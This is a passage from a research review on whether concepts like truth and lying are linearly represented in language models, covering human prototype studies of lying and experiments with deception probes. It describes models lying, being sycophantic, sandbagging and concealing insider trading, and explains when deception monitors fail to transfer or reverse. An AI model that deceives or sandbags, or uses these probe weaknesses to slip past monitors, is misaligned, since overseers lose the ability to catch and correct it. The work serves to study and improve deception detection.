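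The experiment used only a few conversations, some of them extreme. It also recorded activations after the answer had begun, so it could not show whether the directions caused the answers. Separate steering tests found that the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. These reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version. This is discouraging because Marks and Tegmark had found that truth directions were more consistent in larger models. A larger model can apparently have a more general truth direction for simple statements and still adapt more to a role. Post-training can also move truth directions, as the section on honesty and lying explains.

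### Do models share human similarities?

The argument from human concepts to model geometry also assumes that models learn the structure of human concepts. Studies of colour offer some support for this. A 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou and others, cited by Gupta and colleagues, found that language models represent colours in a way that reflects how people perceive them. Modell and colleagues found that in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns text into vectors, colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel and dates formed a loop in calendar order.

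The loops match human concepts better in their order than in their distances. Modell and colleagues compared distances along each loop with distances on an ideal circle. The match was close for dates, with a correlation of 0.97, but weaker for colours. Before making the comparison, they had to reduce the vectors to a few dimensions, and the dimensions they discarded often had clear structure too. They suggest that the model represents similarity in a richer way than a simple circle does. They compared the model with ideal shapes, not with people's ratings, so the results do not establish whether people would space the colours or dates the same way.

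The direct comparisons with people by Kaushik and Thompson and by Dorszewski and colleagues covered countries and images, but not honesty, harm or any other moral concept. Lampinen and colleagues' ethics probe classified answers as ethical or unethical, but did not test whether the model groups different wrongs as people do.

Even where people and models agree, the model need not have copied a human similarity space. Gupta and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that trace geometric patterns in models to statistical regularities in the training data. For days of the week, the way people use the words may be enough to produce a circle. Human concepts would then shape a model only as far as they shape what people write. Writing may reflect human concepts of colours and dates well, because people describe them in regular ways. It is less certain to do so for lies, because a successful lie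 reads like an honest statement.

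## Which kinds of concept should be linear, and what would test it

Researchers have to test each concept for linearity separately, but what makes something an instance of a concept gives them some basis for predicting the result. Something might qualify by having enough of a quality, by resembling a typical case, by meeting a definition, or by its relation to something else. Each leads to a different prediction about a model's activations.

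### Similarity and definitions

The psychologist James Hampton argues that human concepts serve too many purposes to share a common structure. In *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (2024), he writes that many everyday concepts, such as fruit and furniture, depend on similarity to a prototype, which suits them to spatial models. Legal, mathematical and some scientific concepts may not depend on similarity in this way.

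In Hampton's model of prototype concepts, people weight each typical feature by its importance, add up the weights of the features an item has, and count the item as an instance of the concept if the total passes a threshold. A linear probe does the same calculation. If a language model has a direction for each feature, such a concept should be linearly decodable.

Concepts with definitions can be linear too, at least in the weakest sense. Hampton's example is the crime of receiving stolen goods. To convict, a jury must find that the accused possessed the property, that someone had stolen it, and that the accused knew this. If a model has a direction for each condition, with a reading of 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, a threshold of 2.5 on the sum separates the guilty from everyone else. But the sum does not measure how guilty someone is, because a person who unknowingly bought stolen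 goods scores 2 out of 3 and is innocent.

One word can also have both kinds of meaning. People defer to biologists about whether a whale is a fish but go by resemblance when judging how typical a fish it is. "Deception" may work similarly, so a developer's strict definition could differ from the everyday meaning the model has learned.

### Features that add and features that interact

In a weighted sum, each feature counts the same whatever the other features are. *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts* (Hampton, Storms and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people classify things this way. In the study, 375 students classified hybrid plants and animals, such as a creature that looks like a crab but has offspring like a lobster's, and 320 classified hybrid artifacts. The living things varied in appearance, internal biology and offspring, and the artifacts in appearance, original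 function and current function. To compare effects, the researchers converted the share of "yes" answers to z-scores, which are 0 at 50% and rise as the share grows.

For artifacts, the effects of the features mostly added up. Changing the current function lowered the score by 1.86 when the other two features fitted the category and by 1.70 when neither did. For living things, the features interacted. Changing the offspring lowered the score by 1.74 when the other two features fitted, but by only 0.68 when neither did. One wrong feature was apparently enough to make people doubt that the creature belonged to the species. Hybrid creatures also tended to fall into neither category, while some hybrid artifacts tended to fall into both.

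A flat boundary is still possible with interactions like these. In the published averages for living things, most students said "yes" when at least two of the three features fitted and "no" otherwise. Giving each feature a weight of 1 and setting the threshold at 1.5 therefore reproduces the majority verdict for all eight combinations. The interaction affects how strongly people agree, so it matters more for a monitor that measures degree than for one that only sorts cases.

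### Predictions for language models

Neither of these papers makes predictions about activations. The predictions below are inferences from them and from the work on similarity, convexity and training described earlier.

| Structure of the concept | Predicted geometry | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A graded scale between opposites, such as safe and dangerous | One direction | A probe trained at one end of the scale fails at the other |
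| Cues that add up, such as the features of furniture | One direction, made of separable parts | The effect of one cue on the projection depends on the other cues |
| A family of loosely related cases, such as games | Several directions | A probe trained on one kind of case detects all the others |
| A relation between two things, such as a belief and a statement | No direction unless the model computes the relation | The relation is linearly decodable wherever its two parts are |
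| Features whose weights depend on context | Directions that transfer poorly | A probe trained in one context works equally well in others |

The prediction for graded scales is the least certain, because models store some ordered quantities, such as years, along curves. A probe trained only on the two extremes might still order cases correctly if they lie on a gentle curve, so the test in the table compares the two ends.

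A single-direction monitor can cover a family of cases even if the cases have several directions. Suppose a model stores nine sycophantic habits along nine perpendicular directions. A probe that adds all nine readings could flag any of them, but it would be less sensitive to each habit than a separate probe for that habit. If the readings have independent noise of the same size, the sum has three times as much noise as one reading, while a single habit adds no more signal than before. Steering along the sum would also change all nine habits at once.

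For context, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, provide a formula. Let s be +1 or −1 depending on whether the concept is present, and c be +1 or −1 for two contexts. Apart from a constant, the average activation is

s**g**₁ + c**g**₂ + sc**g**₃,

where **g**₁ is the part of the concept that both contexts share and **g**₃ is an interaction. The concept's direction is then **g**₁ + **g**₃ in one context and **g**₁ − **g**₃ in the other. If **g**₁ and **g**₃ are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between these directions is

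(|**g**₁|² − |**g**₃|²) / (|**g**₁|² + |**g**₃|²).

If the interaction is half as long as the shared part, the cosine is 0.6. Under Yang and colleagues' approximation, a probe with a 2.3% error rate in its own context would then have an error rate of about 11.5% in the other. A monitor's errors could therefore increase fivefold even when the context effect leaves most of a direction intact. If the two parts are equally long, the probe does no better than guessing.

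### Lying as a mismatch

Lying shows why relations are a special case. Let b be +1 if the model believes a claim and −1 if it disbelieves it. Let a be +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. The product ab is +1 when the statement matches the belief and −1 when it doesn't, so

m = (1 − ab) / 2

is 0 for a sincere statement and 1 for a statement the model believes false. Lying involves more than this, since an actor's lines aren't lies, but a lie detector has to pick up at least the mismatch.

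Suppose an activation has only two entries, b and a. A linear probe computes w₁b + w₂a + k, where w₁ and w₂ are weights and k is an offset. The scores for the two sincere cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2k because the weighted terms cancel. The same is true of the two mismatches, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs therefore have the same average score, so no threshold can separate them. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

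If the model also stores ab as a third entry, a linear readout can recover m exactly, with a weight of −½ on that entry and an offset of ½.

Models seem to store such products at least sometimes. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model, truth depends on whether an attribute matches its subject, and it becomes linear only after the model has compared the two and normalised the result. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a 2024 observation by Samuel Marks that models commonly have directions for the "exclusive or" of two features, which, like the mismatch, is true when exactly one of the two is true.

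However, in the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one commenter described a preliminary attempt to reproduce the finding in a different model. Probes for each of the two features were over 90% accurate, but the probe for their exclusive or reached at most 75%. A linear probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't represent the product of the two features, so a lie detector tested on all four combinations of features should be compared with a baseline of 75%, not 50%.

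Even when a model stores the product of belief and assertion, a probe may not use it. *Compressed Computation* analyses a small network in which the weights for reading the exclusive or of two features were about 2.4 times as large overall as those for reading a single feature. Most probes are trained with regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which favours the single feature when both fit the data. If a training set contains only claims the model believes, every lie in it is a denial, and a probe that reads only the assertion scores perfectly. That probe would get every case wrong on claims the model disbelieves. A test of a lie detector therefore needs all four combinations of belief and assertion.

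A stored product can also interfere with other probes, because it is an interaction in Yang and colleagues' sense. A longer ab component makes a mismatch easier to detect, but it also widens the angle between the belief direction for assertions and the one for denials, so a belief probe trained only on assertions would do worse on denials.

### What counts as a test

A linear probe that classifies all its training examples correctly may have learned nothing. In d dimensions, a probe has d weights and a threshold, so it has d + 1 adjustable numbers. If there are at most d + 1 examples, in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on), a hyperplane can fit any labelling of them. For example, a straight line can divide three such points in a plane in all eight possible ways. For the four corners of a square, it can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two group opposite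 corners together, as the mismatch does. These counts follow from Cover's theorem, which *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) uses to explain why almost any set of points becomes separable in enough dimensions.

Safety datasets are usually well within this limit. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used about 1,200 statements for most of its basic types of truth, with activations of 8,192 dimensions. If those activations were in general position, a hyperplane could separate the statements perfectly even if the labels were random. The activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 dimensions, so fitting random labels would need large weights on tiny differences, which regularisation discourages. Still, *RAPTOR* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could perfectly separate the training examples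 in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset. Those were real labels, but a linear classifier might have been able to separate the same examples with random labels too.

Testing on new examples removes most of this problem, because a probe fitted to random labels should score about 50% on them. In a small dataset, however, an uneven split between training and test examples can push the score below 50%. Suppose five of ten statements about India are true. If the training set happens to include all five true statements and three of the false ones, the probe may learn to call statements about India true and so get the two remaining false ones wrong. Commenters in the exclusive-or discussion thought this effect explained why some probes had scored below 50%.

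Control labels help show whether a probe has learned something other than the concept. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher trains a second probe on random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's to get a measure called selectivity. The researcher can also assign the random labels according to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives every activation from the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, so a control probe can succeed only by recognising the position. For a deception probe, a developer could give all prompts from the same template the same random label.

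Accurate predictions on new examples still don't prove that training created the direction. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated networks whose inputs depended on two known quantities. Once the networks were about 100 units wide, linear probes recovered both quantities from a network with random weights as well as from a trained one. The networks differed in how much of the variation in their activations the two quantities explained. At a width of 1,024, this was 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 78% in one trained without it, compared with about 20% in wide random networks. That test is too strict for honesty, because an honesty direction could be useful without explaining much of the variation in a language model's activations. Running the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights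 is a fairer check.

Comparing a linear probe with a small neural network is especially useful for relations, such as a mismatch between belief and assertion. If a model computes the mismatch partway through its layers, a linear probe should be able to decode belief and assertion separately in some early layers, but only the neural network should be able to decode the mismatch there. In later layers, both should be able to decode it. The neural network needs to be tested on control labels too, because it can fit arbitrary patterns more easily than a linear probe can. Hewitt and Liang found that, for part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than neural networks of similar accuracy.

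How strict a transfer test is depends on what changes between training and testing. *Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes trained on one subject, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.000 on others, such as science. All the lies came from the same prompt template, though, so the probes may have detected the template. Testing the probes on lies elicited in a different way would be stricter.

Testing whether the model uses the direction requires an intervention. Adding a mismatch direction should change whether the model later describes its statement as sincere, without changing its factual answers. If those answers change too, the direction probably also carries belief. Adding a random direction of the same length provides a baseline.

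### Why failed transfer does not prove absence

A probe can fail in a new domain even when a shared direction exists. Suppose deception adds (1, 2) to activations in one domain and (1, −1) in another, where the first entry is the shared part and the second is specific to each domain. A difference-of-means probe trained in the first domain has weights (1, 2). In the second domain, deception changes the probe's score by 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, so deceptive answers score lower than honest ones. A probe with weights (1, 0) would work in both domains, as would one with weights (1, 0.5), the average of the two differences.

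Ying and colleagues found a case like this. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements largely failed on sycophantic lies, but a probe trained on all the domains together worked. They conclude that a general direction exists but the first probes did not find it.

But success with joint training is weak evidence that the domains share a single concept. If the differences between the class averages in several domains are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some direction always separates the averages in every domain. In thousands of dimensions, a handful of unrelated differences will almost always meet this condition. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe trained on all of its question-answering tasks did about as well as the sum of the separate probes, as one would expect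 if the joint probe combined unrelated detectors.

A better test is to train a probe on several domains and test it on one left out. Azizian and colleagues found that such probes did substantially worse than probes trained on the target task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that training on three datasets instead of one raised performance on an unseen dataset by 23 to 42 percentage points in three models. These results are compatible, because a probe can improve a great deal and still do worse than one trained on the target. *The Confidence Manifold* excludes from its average a dataset with an unusual format, on which single-dataset probes scored below chance.

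The angle between two probes isn't a reliable substitute for these tests. Azizian and colleagues take low cosines between probe weights as evidence that tasks have separate truth directions. Ying and colleagues object that an ordinary cosine gives equal importance to dimensions in which activations hardly vary. For example, probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) look nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.8. But if activations have a variance of 1 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, a cosine adjusted for the activations' covariance accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.

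## Honesty and lying

In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker knows it is false, and they mean to deceive someone. Because these features usually occur together, a probe trained on typical lies can score well by detecting any one of them. Probes for lying in language models often have an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but do little better than chance on some other kinds. This may be because models store different kinds of dishonesty separately, or because the training examples don't isolate what they have in common.

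### The human concept of a lie

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay argued that the English word "lie" has a prototype, not a strict definition. The prototype has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Coleman and Kay wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of elements. *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) reproduces them with small changes. In the story with all three elements, someone who has eaten a cake denies it. In another, a girl who wants to avoid a maths test tells her mother she is ill, and then turns out to have a fever. She believes her statement is false and means to deceive, but it is true. In a third, a guest at a dismal dinner tells the hostess it was a terrific party, without expecting her to believe it.

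Readers said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that other people would agree. Coleman and Kay converted the answers to a seven-point scale, from 1 for "very sure it was not a lie" to 7 for "very sure it was a lie", with 4 for readers who couldn't say.

The story with all three elements had by far the highest average score, and the story with none had by far the lowest. The eight stories form 19 pairs in which one story has every element of the other and at least one more. In all 19, most people gave the story with more elements the higher score, according to Coleman and Kay's conclusion, as quoted in hellog's Japanese blog post *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016). Coleman and Kay then compared stories that differed in exactly two elements to see which elements mattered most. The speaker's belief that the statement was false mattered most, followed by the intent to deceive and then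 actual falsity.

The order of these elements can vary by language. Adha reports that Arabic and Spanish speakers also put belief first, but found a different order among 102 Indonesian speakers. We estimated each element's effect from Adha's published averages by comparing the four stories that have it with the four that don't. Actual falsity raised the score by 3.1 points, intent to deceive by 1.4, and believed falsity by 0.7. The story about the girl with the unexpected fever scored 3.3, compared with 4.7 to 6.0 in studies of other languages. A language model trained on text from many cultures may therefore learn from people who weigh these elements differently.

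The elements also interacted. Among statements meant to deceive, the speaker's belief that the statement was false raised the Indonesian score by 1.8 points when the statement was actually false, but made almost no difference when it was true. These figures are rough, because the stories differ in other ways. In one, a nurse's honest mistake could send a patient for the wrong operation, and some respondents may have judged the harm.

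Sweetser (1987), in *The definition of lie*, argued that the meaning of "lie" depends on a cultural model of how people exchange information. *A Cultural Theory of Information Exchange* (2010) summarises the model as three rules: help other people, give them knowledge, and say what you believe. People also assume that their beliefs are normally true. Under these assumptions, the elements of a lie occur together, because a speaker whose beliefs are true must disbelieve anything false they say, and giving someone false information breaks the rule about helping. The elements separate when an assumption fails, for example when the speaker is mistaken or cares more about politeness than information.

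More recent experiments give reason to doubt that a lie needs an intent to deceive. In *Lying, Uptake, Assertion, and Intent*, Turri and Turri told people about a traveller who falsely tells a local man in a lift that she visited an art museum that day. In one version, she knows he doesn't understand English, so she has no chance of deceiving him. People still tended to agree that she lied (an average of 5.46 out of 7), but were unsure whether she intended to deceive (3.76). When the man understood English, the averages were 5.74 and 5.70.

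Turri and Turri also found evidence that people's judgments of lying depend on whether they think the speaker has asserted something. An actor on stage, for example, says many false things without asserting them. In another experiment, the average lie rating was 5.65 when the traveller's statement was false and 1.84 when it was true. But the traveller presumably knew whether she had been to a museum, so the result doesn't show whether people were responding to the statement's falsity or to what she believed.

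Most philosophers don't think a statement has to be false to be a lie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe, made with the intention that someone else will believe it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether language models lie under pressure, uses a similar definition. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives without pressure to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent.

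### What the human concept predicts

If a language model has one direction for each of Coleman and Kay's elements, a lie with all three differs from an ordinary true statement by the sum of the three directions. A difference-of-means probe trained on such lies would use this sum as its weights, and its high score wouldn't show which element the probe depends on.

The differences between the elements matter when a probe is used on cases that have only some of them. If the three directions are perpendicular and equally long, and the noise is normally distributed and the same in each, a case with one element moves the probe's score a third as far as a full lie does. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on full lies would then score about 0.78 on cases with one element. A probe trained on cases with one particular element would find a direction about 55 degrees from the first probe's.

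When a model makes a statement, the statement's actual falsity probably has no separate direction, because the model can represent it as false only if it has some basis for doing so. A sincere mistake should therefore give much the same probe reading as a true statement. The remaining components of lying are the model's belief that the statement is false and its intent to deceive. Sweetser's argument suggests adding whether the situation calls for the truth. The true answer is the expected one in ordinary conversation, but a false answer is expected if a user asks the model to play a liar.

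This component could make a probe's readings reverse, instead of just weakening them. Let t be +1 if the model treats a statement as true and −1 if it treats it as false. Let e be +1 if the situation calls for that statement and −1 if it doesn't. A probe that gives t a weight of u and e a weight of v has the score

ut + ve.

In ordinary conversations e = t, so the score is (u + v)t, and the training data cannot determine how the weight is divided between u and v. When the model plays a liar, e = −t, and the score becomes (u − v)t. If u and v are equal, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If v is larger, the probe scores false statements as truer than true ones.

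Coleman, Kay and Sweetser wrote about words, not neural networks, so these predictions are inferences from their work. None of the experiments below varies all the components independently, but several separate at least two.

### From truth probes to deception probes

Similarly, early truth probes trained on affirmative statements, such as "Paris is in France", failed on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Italy". Ying and colleagues note that Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained these failures in 2024 with a two-dimensional truth subspace. One direction represents truth in both kinds of statement, and the other's relation to truth reverses when a statement is negated. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, a probe trained only on affirmative statements weights them equally, and their contributions cancel out on negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement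 removes the problem. The opposite directions that Marks and Tegmark found for "larger" and "smaller" statements are a more extreme example of the same pattern.

These probes detected whether a statement was true, which is different from whether the speaker was lying. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to detect the intent to lie instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The researcher puts the same factual statement after two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to predict from the model's activations which prompt was used. The last five tokens are excluded, so the input usually stops at a fragment like "The blue whale is the", without the word that would make the statement true or false.

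The probe worked surprisingly well on more realistic deception, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests that included sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation) and concealing insider trading. But it also flagged some honest responses, and later work found that it often flagged fiction and role-play. Writing fiction isn't normally considered lying, because the writer doesn't assert that the story is true. The probe's training data didn't separate lying from fiction, because its only examples of deception were themselves role-play, in which the model pretended to be a deceptive person.

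### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer across a wider range of cases, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They started with true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as "a triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
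- ethical, in which the model says whether an action is wrong

They then added two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics, and recorded its answers. They repeated the questions with a short biography of an expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted it as a lie. In the matching honest case, the same expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

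For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed this instruction with either a true or a false statement. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user had asked for falsehoods. That label is debatable, because a true statement from someone who believes it and doesn't want to mislead has none of Coleman and Kay's elements of a lie, even if it breaks the rules of a game.

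Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 when tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But the probes trained on types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. Probes trained on lies also transferred poorly to the types of truth. A probe trained on sycophantic lies had an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional statements, and one trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the types of truth.

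The expectation-inverted results fit the idea that probes detect a mix of truth and what the situation calls for. Because the labels in this set are reversed, a probe that detected only truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that detected only the expected answer would have an AUROC near 1. A fairly even mixture would produce an AUROC of about 0.55. The 0.28 suggests that the probe trained on the inverted set relied more on truth than on expectation.

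Sycophantic lying is harder to explain this way. The model gives the expert's preferred answer in both the honest and the dishonest cases, so a probe that put substantial weight on truth should still distinguish them. The model may store this kind of falsehood along a different direction. Or it may not have lied at all, because a physics professor's opinion is a good reason to change one's mind about a physics question. The model switched answers in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it was confident. Ying and colleagues tried keeping only cases where the model was originally more than 50% confident, and separately only cases where its first answer was correct. Both filters gave similar results. This makes persuasion less likely to be the whole explanation, but a model that is 60% confident can still be persuaded.

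Some of the contrast between the truth and lying datasets may also come from how the researchers built and tested them. They chose the layer and the type of probe that transferred best among the five types of truth, which favours those types over the lies. Four of the five types also used the same prompt and came from the same AI model. But the fifth type, ethical statements, had a different format and source, and transfer to and from it was good too.

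### Predicting which probes transfer

The covariance-adjusted cosine that Ying and colleagues used to predict transfer is called the Mahalanobis cosine. For two probes with weights w and v, it is

(w · Σv) / √((w · Σw)(v · Σv)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each pair of entries varies together. An ordinary cosine leaves out Σ. The top of the fraction is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and the bottom is the product of their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same test examples.

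Its close fit to transfer (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine) is less surprising because the second probe was trained on the target data and classifies it almost perfectly. Any probe whose scores correlate strongly with the second probe's must therefore also classify the data well. Suppose the second probe's scores match the labels exactly, and the first probe's score combines the label with normally distributed noise. A correlation of 0.5 then gives an AUROC of 0.79, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 0.56, close to the results for lying.

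Developers can't use the measure to predict whether a monitor will catch a new kind of deception, because they need labelled examples of that deception to train the second probe.

### General and specific directions

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Like Boxo and colleagues, Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed the direction they had found. This gave them five perpendicular directions that worked across all the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

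Ying and colleagues also removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, then trained new probes on one dataset at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others. In another experiment, the researchers erased everything a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth and retrained probes on the other types. Some of the new probes still transferred to certain datasets but failed on others. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from directions that work everywhere to directions that work for only one kind of case.

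The specific directions are well supported, because the probes were tested on datasets they hadn't been trained on. The evidence for general directions is weaker, because a jointly trained probe can combine several unrelated detectors, and Ying and colleagues tested these directions on the same kinds of data they were trained on. A 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, which Ying and colleagues cite, provides better evidence. Probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, but a probe trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred well to other tasks.

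The two kinds of direction also had different effects when used for steering. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Adding a domain-specific direction raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average. Adding the general direction lowered them by about 7%, and the sycophancy-specific direction lowered them even more.

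These effects were small and mostly changed how confident the model was in answers it already favoured. The test also gave the specific directions an advantage, because most of them came from factual statements and the questions were factual. Still, one would expect this result if the general direction is a sum of specific ones that the model uses for different purposes. Such a sum could be useful for monitoring even though the model never uses it.

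### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to predict text, into a chat assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people like. Ying and colleagues found that truth and sycophantic lying were more closely aligned before post-training than after it. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on four of the types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for Llama-70B and 0.59 for Llama-8B.

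The truth statements were the same for both versions, so the choice of training statements can't fully explain the drop. Post-training seems to have changed how the models represent at least one kind of dishonesty. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But the change in geometry could equally be a result of the sycophancy, since they did not test whether reversing the change would make a model less sycophantic.

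The finding also depends on how the probes are trained. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large weights. Even before post-training, the AUROC was 0.74, which is too low for a reliable monitor.

If the pattern holds more widely, the human concept of lying may be a better guide to base models than to chat models, which are the ones developers mostly need to monitor. A base model learns about lies mainly from people's writing, while a chat model also learns which of its own answers people reward.

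### Probes for particular kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether separate probes for different kinds of deception would work better than one general probe. They used Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method but rewrote the two prompts for each of 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment, bluffing and forgery. They tested the probes on ten datasets of responses from Gemma 2 9B.

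The original pair of prompts gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate validation examples, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best of the specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797. The size of the improvement varied widely:

| Test of deception | Original prompts | Best specialised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the model is told to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
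| Spreading disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts under pressure (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Choosing the best probe after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit, because some probes will do well on a dataset by luck. Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on half of each dataset and testing it on the other half. The chosen probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are mostly real. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The probe designed for a given kind was among the best three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the original probe in 12 of the 16. Knowing the kind of deception in advance helps, but not reliably.

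Probes for six kinds of deception (white lies, evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery and tricks) gave very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.85. The counterfeiting probe's scores differed from all of these, including forgery's, although most people would probably consider counterfeiting and forgery closely related. The model therefore seems to have several directions for deception, as one would expect from the human concept, but they do not match the categories people use.

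Natarajan and colleagues analyzed 2,000 probes and found that the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent instead of the content of a statement. But the prompts define the distinction a probe is meant to detect, so changing them was likely to matter more than changing the facts. The prompts also change the role the model plays, and a probe could be detecting that role instead of intent.

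In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving things out. A customer then asked whether Boeing had known about a software problem before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that this probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This would also explain why its AUROC for lies about known facts was below 0.5, since many of those prompts give the model a role that requires lying.

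On nine of the ten datasets, linear probes trained on the dataset's own examples separated honest from deceptive responses almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.993. But these probes may have relied on cues specific to each dataset, such as deceptive answers being longer or more formal in a particular scenario.

### Is the problem in the model or the training data?

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that ambiguous training data can make a truth probe fail on a model that has learned to deceive, even if the model hasn't hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the paper's experiments, the prompt gives a model a secret number, either 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one.

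On ally trials, the true number and the prescribed answer (the one the model is supposed to give) are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". It is the same ambiguity as between t and e above. On rival trials, the two are always opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the true number must have an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

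Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. In the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true number on rival trials, so its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true number was still linearly decodable, and the first probe had apparently followed the prescribed answer instead.

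The comparison somewhat favors the second probe, which was trained on twice as many examples, including labelled lies. The task is also much simpler than real deception. The prompt states the secret number, so the probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu also tried versions in which the model had to infer the number, but none of the models deceived reliably in those versions.

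Another of his results shows that the probe's training data can't be the only cause of its failure. He trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same task with different training settings. One learned to lie to rivals, and its ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.056. The other gave rivals the same answer whatever the number was, and its ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.815. Both probes' training data was equally ambiguous, so the outcome also depended on what each model had learned.

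Comparisons between models or prompts can also mislead when a new probe is trained for each one. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different instructions about deceiving rivals and trained a probe for each. The probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he used a single probe for all 14, trained under a separate instruction, the range was only 0.875 to 1.000, so much of the apparent change came from retraining the probe. Ying and colleagues also used separate probes for base and chat models, so some of the drop they attribute to post-training could have the same cause. The dependence on the weight penalty in the Qwen models makes this more plausible.

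Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for a way to make probes transfer without changing their training data. They trained probes on role-playing deception in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. First, they found the principal components of the role-play activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Then they searched the top 100 for a small set on which a role-play probe would transfer well.

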